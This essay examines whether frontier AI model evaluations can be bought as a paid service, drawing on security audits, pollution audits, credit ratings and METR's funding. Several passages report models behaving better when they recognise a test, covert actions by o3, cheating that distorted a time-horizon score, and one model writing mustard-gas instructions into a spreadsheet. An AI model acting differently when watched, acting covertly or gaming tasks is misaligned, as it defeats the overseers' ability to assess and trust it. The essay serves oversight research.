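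ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means that a company's system for managing its security risks meets the standard's requirements. It does not guarantee that nobody can break in. Certification bodies issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check that the certifiers are competent. ISO (2022) cites a 2021 survey that counted more than 50,000 certificates in over 140 countries. The many suppliers include NSF (*ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*) and DNV (*ISO/IEC 27001 Certification*). Both are accredited, and a client can go to either for a certificate against the same requirements.

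The buyer of any of these services gets an agreed scope and a known method, and several suppliers can do roughly the same job. The two kinds of audit also have published criteria. The work still requires judgment. NIST warns that penetration testing is labour-intensive and "requires great expertise", and notes that a manual search can find obscure vulnerabilities that automatic scanners miss. Scope is one of the most important and most overlooked parts of a test, according to PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a standard for penetration testers. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) states that applying the SOC 2 criteria "in actual situations requires judgment".

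The work can also be done badly, or perhaps not at all. In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to audit firms that approved the reports without properly checking them, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve disputes parts of this, as Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* notes. If the allegations are true, hundreds of customers bought a precisely specified product that gave them almost no information about their security.

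Standards still help when something goes wrong, because investigators can check the work against them. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* carries a notice that the institute is investigating anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor and will act against members who broke professional standards, lacked a licence or didn't take part in peer review. Someone who suspected a frontier evaluator of careless work would have much less to check it against.

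### An agreed scope

A contract can easily name a model and a set of tests, but the client usually wants to know how the model will behave outside those tests, and results carry over rather poorly from one setting to another. METR (2026) found that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter.

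Safety results can also fail to carry over from one setting to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a small pilot in which the model worked on a simulated desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet. Anthropic found kinds of misuse there that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. In one case the model put detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. An evaluator hired to test the model in conversation could have fulfilled the contract and still missed this. Penetration testers also miss things outside their scope, but their client can normally list the systems it left out, whereas nobody has a complete list of the situations in which people will use a general-purpose model.

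An audit can also miss rare failures. Anthropic's main automated audit used around 100,000 queries to the model, and Anthropic says an audit of that size is guaranteed to miss some very rare ones, because the public will use the model far more.

### A method that runs out

METR's time-horizon evaluation is one of the better-documented procedures in the field, and at first sight it looks like a standard service a lab could order. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose the scaffolding and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Software and staff flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged attempts before METR calculates the result. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

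The procedure works only while the model still fails enough of the tasks. If a model can do nearly every task in a suite, which evaluators call saturation, METR learns that its ability lies above the suite but not how far above. METR was already concerned in January 2026 that relatively few of its tasks were beyond the latest models. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, since very few of its tasks take that long. In June, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol could be 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR (2026) scored the model's cheating.

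Writing longer tasks, the obvious remedy, is slow and probably expensive. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. A single attempt at a 16-hour task takes two working days, and a failed attempt yields no completion time. As of January, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. METR (2026) thought correcting for errors in task lengths might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

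By METR's January figures, models' horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. If that continued, models would outgrow a suite that could measure twice today's horizon in about three months. A lab can order a run of the current suite whenever METR has time, but it can't order a run of the next one until someone builds it.

The result also depends on elicitation, which is hard to put in a contract. METR got some idea of how much the set-up matters when it replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6 and that for o3 from 94 to 78, while that for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. The confidence intervals were wide, and METR found a statistically significant difference in task scores only for the two OpenAI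 models, so the choice of software probably made a modest difference.

A client could make results easier to compare by insisting on a particular set-up, but another set-up might draw out more of the model's capabilities, and there is no obvious point at which to stop looking for a better one. A contract can specify how many days the evaluator spends on elicitation, but it can't guarantee success. Penetration testers also stop when the client's time runs out, so elicitation alone doesn't make frontier evaluation different in kind from penetration testing.

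### No agreed pass mark

A frontier evaluation differs most clearly from a penetration test or a security certificate in its criteria. Anthropic did set thresholds in advance for the risk that a model could do AI research autonomously. As long as a model scored below them on certain benchmark tasks, Anthropic could easily rule out the need for ASL-4, the next of its AI Safety Levels. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those thresholds, so its scores no longer gave Anthropic an easy way to rule out ASL-4, though they didn't show that the model needed it. Anthropic still concluded that it did not, based mainly on qualitative impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and a survey of Anthropic's own employees.

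Anthropic was open about this, and it had promised to write sabotage risk reports for such models so that it would not have to rely on subjective calls. Its conclusion may well have been right. But an outside contractor asked in January whether Opus 4.6 passed would have had a threshold that the model had roughly reached and no agreed test to use next.

The sabotage risk reports resemble a SOC 2 report in some ways. A company's management makes written claims, for example that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, and an outsider, in this case METR, gives an opinion on them. But the reports lack a shared written standard for how much evidence "very unlikely" requires. Two competent reviewers could disagree about that, and neither could look up the answer.

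Regulation has not yet filled the gap. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for rigorous, state-of-the-art evaluations and for safety margins. Apollo Research, writing with AVERI in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), was still asking for guidelines on what access to a model should count as state of the art. That procedural question is probably easier than the question of how much risk of losing control is acceptable.

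How much risk is acceptable is only partly a technical question. A SOC 2 auditor can reasonably measure a company against its own commitments, because customers who rely on the report can read it and go elsewhere. But most of the people who would be harmed by a catastrophic loss of control have no contract with the lab. An evaluator can estimate the risk to them, but has no particular authority to decide how much of it they should bear.

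### Few suppliers

A lab that wants a time-horizon measurement can't easily get it from someone else if METR is busy. METR says that its capacity is limited and that it can't promise to cover every release. When it last updated its public chart, it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, three recent models from large labs. METR keeps some of its tasks private, because a lab could train on published ones and spoil the test, but this also prevents a competitor from running the same suite. Apollo says it has worked with all the frontier labs on evaluations before release, which suggests that the labs have few alternatives.

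Evaluation tools are becoming more standard. METR has moved to Inspect, and Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source package that lets outsiders run automated behavioural audits on models from different developers. No established body accredits evaluators the way accreditation bodies check ISO certifiers, though California's planned framework for independent verification organisations might lead to one. With open tools and some form of accreditation, a shortage of suppliers could be temporary.

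### When a clean result shows little

Evaluation awareness can affect the whole of a propensity evaluation, because a model that notices it is being tested may behave better. A server doesn't behave better because it has noticed a penetration tester. The evaluation is a bit like phoning a help-desk employee to talk him out of a password when he has heard that someone will try that week.

The best evidence that thinking it is being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from a joint study in which Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being tested, and in another comparison it fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted them. Because they changed the reasoning themselves, the result is more than a correlation. But an ordinary customer can't edit a model's reasoning, so an outside evaluator can repeat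 the experiment only if the lab allows it.

How often models recognise a test is hard to measure, because counting only the times they mention it can miss many cases. Anthropic examined what happened inside Claude Mythos Preview as well as what it wrote, and found that the model was aware of being tested but didn't mention it in 6.5% of cases, and mentioned it in 0.8% (figures quoted by Apollo Research).

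How often a model mentions being evaluated can be a misleading measure of how well it recognises tests. The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days looking for attempts by Opus 4.6 to sabotage AI safety research and found none. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models directly, Opus 4.6 was better at recognising evaluations. Given one real and one simulated conversation, it picked out the evaluation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5, where guessing would give 50%. Given a single simulated conversation, it recognised it as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

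A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deceptive model would misbehave in half of an evaluator's scenarios if it believed they were real. Its chance of getting through 20 of them without misbehaving would be about one in a million, so a clean result would practically rule such a model out. Now suppose it recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It then misbehaves in 5% of scenarios, and its chance of getting through all 20 rises to about 36% (0.95²⁰). If a harmless model always passes, a client who started with a 10% suspicion that the model was deceptive should still have a suspicion of nearly 4%. If the model recognises every test, a clean result shouldn't change the client's mind at all. These calculations also assume that the scenarios are independent. A model that has learned to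 recognise one evaluator's style will probably recognise most of that evaluator's scenarios, so adding more doesn't help much.

Some evidence suggests that the real effect is smaller than this. Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and reran its behavioural tests. It concluded that awareness might modestly reduce concerning behaviour in tests. It thought that even a much less aware version would behave substantially better than the older Opus 4.1 and only slightly worse than the original results suggested. I find this moderately reassuring about Opus 4.6, though the lab ran the experiment on its own model. Apollo and AVERI want outside evaluators to be able to suppress awareness too. A lab could agree to that in a contract, so the client can solve part of the problem by granting access.

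### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 Apollo gave no formal assessment of the alignment of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 because it judged that it could not say anything useful in the time available. Anthropic gave it an early checkpoint of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It helped write and endorsed a statement in Anthropic's system card that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint.

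Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 system-card assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, and Opus 4.6 is the only one for which Apollo declined to give a formal finding. On the same day, Apollo published a finding on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had scored nearly perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research. That was a capability result, which evaluation awareness affects less. The nearly perfect score also suggests that the tests were close to the limit of what they could measure. In May, Apollo reported on Meta's Muse Spark even though the model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen, so high awareness doesn't always prevent an evaluator from reporting something. With Opus 4.6, the shortage of time seems to have mattered as well.

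Apollo generally charges for its work. Under a fixed-price contract for a report on this model by the release date, it could have met the terms by describing its tests accurately, writing that it had found no egregious misalignment and adding a paragraph about awareness. Every sentence would have been true, but many readers would have taken the report as evidence in the model's favour, which Apollo thought it was not.

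Under a contract that paid for Apollo's time, the client would have received some exploratory testing and a warning that this kind of test wasn't working on its model. I think the warning would have been worth paying for, since the lab's own alignment tests might have had the same weakness. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence issue a disclaimer of opinion, and they can still charge for the work. An evaluator's contract could allow the same, provided the fee didn't depend on reaching a verdict. But no contract could have provided the missing assessment by 5 February, because the experiments it required did not exist yet.

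### What labs can already buy

A lot of frontier evaluation is already routine. Anthropic's system card reports that Andon Labs tested Opus 4.6 on its Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and that the American government's testing centre assessed the model's hacking ability. Commercial evaluators such as Irregular and Vals AI do similar work. A hacking test is relatively easy to specify because it often has a result that both sides can check, such as whether the agent got into the target system.

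Routine benchmark runs can also lead to arguments about cheating, but usually less is at stake. After Anthropic improved its detection of cheating, it reduced Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, from 83.97% to 83.73%. A client could accept a correction that small, but the same kind of decision about cheating changed Sol's time horizon by a factor of more than 20.

Buyers also sometimes pay for a method before it is finished. ISO published the first edition of ISO 27001 in 2005 and has replaced it twice since. Companies held tens of thousands of certificates before the current edition appeared in October 2022. NIST's guide to security testing also replaced an earlier guideline on testing networks (NIST, 2008). Paying customers may even have helped these standards develop, since inspectors learn more about what works with each inspection.

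I find this reply fairly persuasive, with one reservation. The first edition of ISO 27001 specified what an auditor should look for, and later editions improved on it. Evaluators don't really have even a first version of such a standard for testing whether a model would act against its developers once released. Selling inspections before one exists carries some risk, because people may treat a trial run as a final judgment, as some did with METR's early work on GPT-4.

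An unfinished method also doesn't mean that the money has to come from donors or governments. Companies pay for research whose results they can't predict, and a lab could pay an evaluator for a month of open-ended work. A lab has less reason to pay for things that every lab would use, such as a set of 40-hour tasks with measured human times, because its competitors would benefit without paying and it might not want to face a harder test soon. So I think the unfinished method is a good reason to fund the development of shared tests separately, but a much weaker reason not to charge for tests that already work.

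The table shows roughly where the line falls at present.

| Work | Can a contract specify it today? | What the contract can fix | What it can't promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an existing benchmark on a named version of a model | Yes | Tasks, scaffolding, number of attempts, rules for scoring cheating | That the score reflects the model's full ability |
| Testing hacking ability against chosen targets | Mostly | Targets, tools, time, what counts as success | That a better-equipped attacker would also fail |
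| Attacking a lab's safeguards or monitoring | Mostly | Access, working days, rules, how to report flaws | That no serious flaws remain |
| Reviewing a lab's risk report | Partly | Documents, interviews, deadline, right to publish | Agreement on how much evidence is enough |
| Comparing a model's deception or sabotage with its predecessor's | Partly | Scenarios, models to compare, access to reasoning | That both models took the scenarios for real |
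| Measuring time horizons well above 16 hours | Not yet | Money and time for writing new tasks | A reliable figure by a given date |
| Explaining unexpected behaviour | Only the effort | First questions, access to records, initial number of days | An explanation, or an end date |
| Judging that a model will not scheme after release | No | Access and effort | A sound verdict, since there is neither an adequate test nor an agreed pass mark |

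## What happens to findings when the inspected company pays the inspector?

Suppose an inspector has found something bad and could soften the report, perhaps by choosing gentler words or leaving out a doubtful result. As a rough illustration, softening pays when

*pR* > *qL*

Here *p* is how much an adverse finding adds to the chance of losing the client, and *R* is the value of future work for that client. *q* is the chance that somebody exposes the softened report, and *L* is what the inspector then loses. The inequality leaves out the inspector's conscience, and nobody has measured these terms for an AI evaluator.

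### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator expects $2 million of future work from a lab. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points, so it has an expected cost of $600,000. A softened report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator $4 million in other business, so its expected cost is $200,000. On average, the evaluator would be $400,000 better off softening the report.

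The table changes one term at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Term it alters | Cost of honesty (*pR*) | Cost of softening (*qL*) | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $600,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment of inspectors | *p* falls from 30% to 5% | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Fixed fee | *R* falls from $2 million to $1 million | $300,000 | $200,000 | Yes, but by less |
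| Re-inspection | *q* rises from 5% to 20% | $600,000 | $800,000 | No |
| Legal liability | *L* rises from $4 million to $13 million | $600,000 | $650,000 | No, narrowly |

Random assignment works because a client that can't choose its next inspector has little to threaten its current one with. A fixed fee does less because the client can still take its ordinary work elsewhere. It removes only the premium for leniency, assumed in the table to be half of the $2 million. The same is true of a rule, like Apollo's, against fees that depend on the result.

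Re-inspection requires a second inspector who can take the same measurement. Liability works only up to what the inspector can pay, so an evaluator with $5 million can't lose $13 million. *R* doesn't have to be money, since an evaluator may value access to a lab's models just as much.

Real inspectors may never make this calculation. Some auditing researchers think that people deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. If so, the threat of exposure may be less effective than the table suggests, because it won't deter inspectors who haven't noticed their own bias.

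### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these terms comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures what the plant releases into the air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules had sensible safeguards, such as barring auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator strike off those who filed false reports.

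In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred from the low price that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, they tested a different system in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 plants that were eligible for this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

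- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

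Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of plants in the old system. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, but the colleges found 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

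The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. So the improvement can't have come just from recruiting more honest auditors. But for particles, auditors in the new system still placed 39% of plants just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

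Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which the economists belong, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The exact size is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system affect it a lot. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

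The dirtiest plants made almost all the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator behaved. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to accurate reports mainly where they had reason to fear the regulator.

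### Which part of the treatment worked?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from moving the payment to a central pool and how much came from random assignment, the higher fee, the re-checks or the bonuses. Every plant in the new system got all of these changes, and the sample was too small to test each one separately.

When the bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The re-checks may have helped too, because auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after a surprise check. But the researchers had not randomised either change, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

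Duflo and colleagues thought the parts of the reform depended on one another. If a central pool pays but plants still choose their auditors, plants will look for lenient ones. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they may keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Auditors who are assigned at random but paid too little can't afford to take the measurements. This seems right, so the experiment is better evidence for the full package than for any simple rule about where the money comes from.

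An Italian reform comes closer to separating the effect of choosing the inspector from the effect of paying them. Italian towns must have professional auditors check their budgets, and until the reform the mayor in effect picked them. In 2011 the government decided to draw auditors by lot instead, as each town's current auditor finished their term, but left the rules on auditors' pay unchanged. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied 5,603 towns, comparing those where the term happened to end early with those where it ended later.

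Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by about 8% and their debt repayments by about 9%, mostly by collecting more property tax. The effect was larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment, as one would expect if *p* matters.

The Italian study measured towns' finances, though, not whether the auditors' reports were true. The lottery also changed who the auditors were. Before it, 31% lived in the town they audited, and afterwards fewer than 1% did, so part of the effect may come from breaking up friendships. In specialist work, an inspector picked by lot has no obligation to the client but may also know less about it. A more recent summary of the study reports that the gains were larger where auditors had more expertise, which Vannutelli takes as a sign that there may be a trade-off between bias and information.

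Gujarat later adopted a compromise between the old system and the experiment. The regulator approved random assignment, a set fee and re-checks in 2012, and introduced its reforms in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. J-PAL reports that software now picks the auditor, but the plants still pay, at a fixed price. Gujarat evidently thought it was more important to stop plants from choosing their auditors than to stop them from paying.

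### Credit ratings when the borrower pays

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. So for about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

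While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general change in the economy can't easily explain why S&P's ratings caught up.

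In the published version, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) also found that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where one would expect a conflict of interest, namely those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. Duflo and colleagues cite other research that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. It found a bigger gap in ratings where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which is roughly the effect of a larger *R*.

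S&P's higher ratings could have been accurate, because an issuer that pays may also share more private information, and S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. Comparing S&P with Moody's is a good way to tell whether S&P changed, but it can't show which agency was right, since Moody's was charging issuers throughout. A conflict of interest is still the more natural explanation, because only certain bonds received higher ratings.

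Changing who pays may replace one bias with another. An experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) suggests that ratings paid for by investors can lean towards what those investors want, though less so when the rated company has more sophisticated investors. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings but thinks it is a mistake to assume that ending this would make ratings accurate. Donors may introduce a similar bias, since someone who funds an AI evaluator because they fear AI may prefer an alarming report to a dull one.

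There is also a theoretical argument that the fee gets too much blame. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* presents a model in which concern for reputation keeps ratings sound under either form of payment. It attributes distorted ratings more to regulators' reliance on them, for instance in deciding how much capital a bank must hold. A model doesn't override the evidence from S&P, but this one is a useful warning for anyone who wants the law to require AI evaluations, because a lab that needs a certificate may not care much whether it is accurate.

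### The rules after Enron

Financial audit is the usual example of company-paid inspection that works well enough. Investors all over the world rely on audited accounts, and the audited company normally hires the auditor. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market with a different arrangement. This is some evidence that company-paid inspection can produce useful information, but the law often requires companies to buy an audit, so the industry's survival is weaker evidence than it would be if they could refuse.

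The arrangement failed badly at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of public companies under a private, nonprofit oversight board that decides who may audit, investigates, and sets fines. The Act restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited, and in 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, added further restrictions and disclosure rules.

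In the inequality, the oversight board should raise *q* and *L*, and the limits on consulting should lower *R*. But *p* changes much less, because the company still pays its auditor and can still replace it. Three former heads of the commission had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt that requirement. It would have weakened the threat of dismissal, since the auditor would have to leave anyway.

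It is hard to say how well the rules worked. Vannutelli writes that time limits and compulsory rotation had limited effect because so few firms dominate the American audit market. She describes the rule as rotating audit firms, which doesn't fit with the account in Duflo and colleagues. American law rotates the partners in charge of an audit, who can hand over to a colleague at the same firm. Her point about concentration may still be right, but it is weak evidence about the reforms as a whole. Most of the rules also reached public companies at about the same time, so, unlike in Gujarat, there is no obvious group of similar companies to compare them with.

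Enron is a warning about relying on *L* alone. Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms in the world, had an enormous amount to lose and lost nearly all of it. Perhaps nobody there thought exposure was likely. Or perhaps the partners closest to Enron were weighing their own gains and losses rather than the firm's, since a partner can depend heavily on one client even when the firm does not.

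### When a reputation for honesty pays

Some auditors were honest even in Gujarat's old system. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by the same economists, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, compares 17 auditors whose work for plants in that system the team had been able to re-check. Fifteen had reported too little pollution on average, but the error was statistically clear for only seven. The worst auditor was off by 1.5 standard deviations, and the best were about right.

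Honest auditors seem to have earned more than dishonest ones, even though a polluting plant might be expected to have no use for them. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, but with only 17 auditors, this difference could easily be chance. Plants that hired the more accurate auditor were also about 22% less likely to face a costly penalty.

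The researchers' explanation is that relatively clean plants hired strict auditors to show the regulator that they were clean. A lenient report would not have served that purpose, and an auditor who softened one report might have lost several such clients. The signal could work only if the regulator knew which auditors were strict, and its head said that it knew the good auditors from the bad ones.

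This is probably the best argument for letting labs pay, since a lab that is confident in its model might prefer a strict evaluator for the same reason. But in Gujarat, 29% of readings were false even though there was a niche for honest auditors. Reputation kept some good auditors in business but did little about the rest, and the plants that most needed a strict auditor were the least likely to choose one.

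### Does the same discipline exist in AI evaluation?

A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, so it can survive losing one, and a scandal over one could drive away many others. An AI evaluator has a handful of possible clients. If five labs each provide a fifth of its income, offending one puts much of its budget at risk, and even an evaluator that never softens a report has to consider that risk when planning next year's staff.

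The small number of evaluators partly offsets this, because a lab that dismisses Apollo can't easily replace it. But no law currently requires outside evaluations, so a displeased lab could drop them altogether. A legal requirement would remove that option and lower *p*, unless more lenient evaluators were available.

Random assignment would also be hard to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and Italy had more than 150,000 accountants authorised to audit. Only a few evaluators can test a frontier model for scheming, and they use different methods. A random draw might assign a hacking expert to look for deception.

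Results are also harder to check than pollution readings. A second team can rerun a benchmark or a hacking test, but evaluators can honestly disagree about much of the rest. An evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI could have published only the lowest of METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody could have called that estimate false.

Later events are least likely to expose a lenient report when the risks are most serious. A model that would act against its developers only in rare circumstances may never encounter those circumstances while in use. If it does cause harm, the evaluator can say, perhaps truthfully, that the test could never have ruled this out. A second evaluator could re-check a sample of assessments, as the engineering colleges did, but it would currently have to ask the lab for access to the same unreleased model.

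Legal liability is weak for much the same reason. AI evaluation has no equivalent of the American audit board, and without agreed tests it is hard to show that an evaluator was careless. A contract could let the lab sue the evaluator for careless work, but the lab is unlikely to sue over a report that was too favorable, and the public has no contract to sue under.

Reputation may be the strongest of these safeguards, because an evaluator that nobody trusts has little else to sell. If exposure in the worked example would destroy the whole organisation, at a cost of $15 million, softening findings stops being profitable once the chance of exposure is above 4%. Apollo's refusal to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 is what an evaluator protecting its reputation would do, but one case can't show how often others would do the same.

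Outsiders learned of Apollo's decision because Anthropic printed it in the system card. If the contract had allowed Anthropic to omit it, Apollo's honesty would not have helped the public. An evaluator's right to publish, or at least to say that a lab has removed something, may improve *q* more than any rule about fees, and is cheaper than setting up a pooled fund.

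## What does METR's work cost, and can donations cover it?

Donors fund METR's work, which lets it avoid the pressure of a paying client. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is probably enough for METR for the next few years. Donations are much less likely to be able to support a whole field of evaluators, and donors can also have interests in the labs.

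### What METR will and won't accept

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, which include its tests of new models, its reviews of labs' risk reports and its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. It also has not accepted funding from AI companies for anything else, though this describes its record and is a little weaker than a rule. METR's *Why donate?* says the organization cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". "At the direction of" presumably covers donations that an employee asks a foundation or a relative to make.

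METR's rule on donations from lab employees used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR had tightened the rule by mid-September 2026, when Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported that it took no money from employees of the labs it evaluates.

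The old limit was high, since half of METR's 2024 contributions would be about $6.8 million, and losing that much would have hurt METR badly. Lab employees also often own shares in their employer, so a harsh report on it could cost them money. The new rule is easier to defend, but METR gives up donations from people who know the risks well and can afford to give.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy makes the accuracy and impartiality of its company assessments its highest priority. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose any that remain in the relevant report. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, under the policy METR also "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". That is an aim, whereas outsiders could in principle have checked the old 50% limit on employees' gifts. METR's donor rule, as worded, bars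 people who work for a lab but not people who own part of one.

METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. The contract is for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems. So METR objects only to fees from the companies it assesses.

### How much it raises, and from whom

METR's first very large grant came through the Audacious Project, an initiative of the conference organisation TED that brings donors together to fund big projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to develop and use tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, more than the total contributions it recorded that year.

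The public figures measure rather different things:

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Audacious Project grant, October 2024 | About $17 million | METR's share of the money for Canary |
| Contributions in 2024 | $13.6 million | Donations recorded in METR's tax filing |
| Spending in 2024 | $8.2 million | All of METR's expenses that year |
| Planned work in 2026 | About $15 million | What METR thought its three main areas of work could use |
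| Commitments, six months to August 2026 | About $71 million | Money that donors have promised |

In 2024, contributions made up 99.7% of METR's revenue. Nearly all the rest was investment income, and METR had no income from services. It ended the year with $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at its 2024 rate of spending. These figures come from the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

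CNBC (2026) compared the $71 million with the $13.6 million of 2024, but the $71 million is in commitments, which donors may pay over several years. If they spread it over three years, it comes to about $24 million a year, which is about 1.7 times the 2024 figure rather than five times. Protos annualised the commitments to $142 million in a heading, which assumes that METR would raise as much again in the following six months.

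METR's list of supporters includes the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Astralis Foundation, as well as individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. Money has also come from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether METR relies on a few of these donors or many. The confidentiality rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also apply to funding.

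METR asks most individual donors to give through every.org, a donation website that passes their money on in batches. These donors can't tie a gift to a particular project, though large funders sometimes do, as with the grant for Canary.

### What the money buys

At the end of 2025, METR had three main areas of work: measuring what AI agents can do, studying how well automated monitors catch misbehaviour, and assessing the risk at each lab and across the industry. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR told donors that it could make excellent use of about $5 million for each area in 2026.

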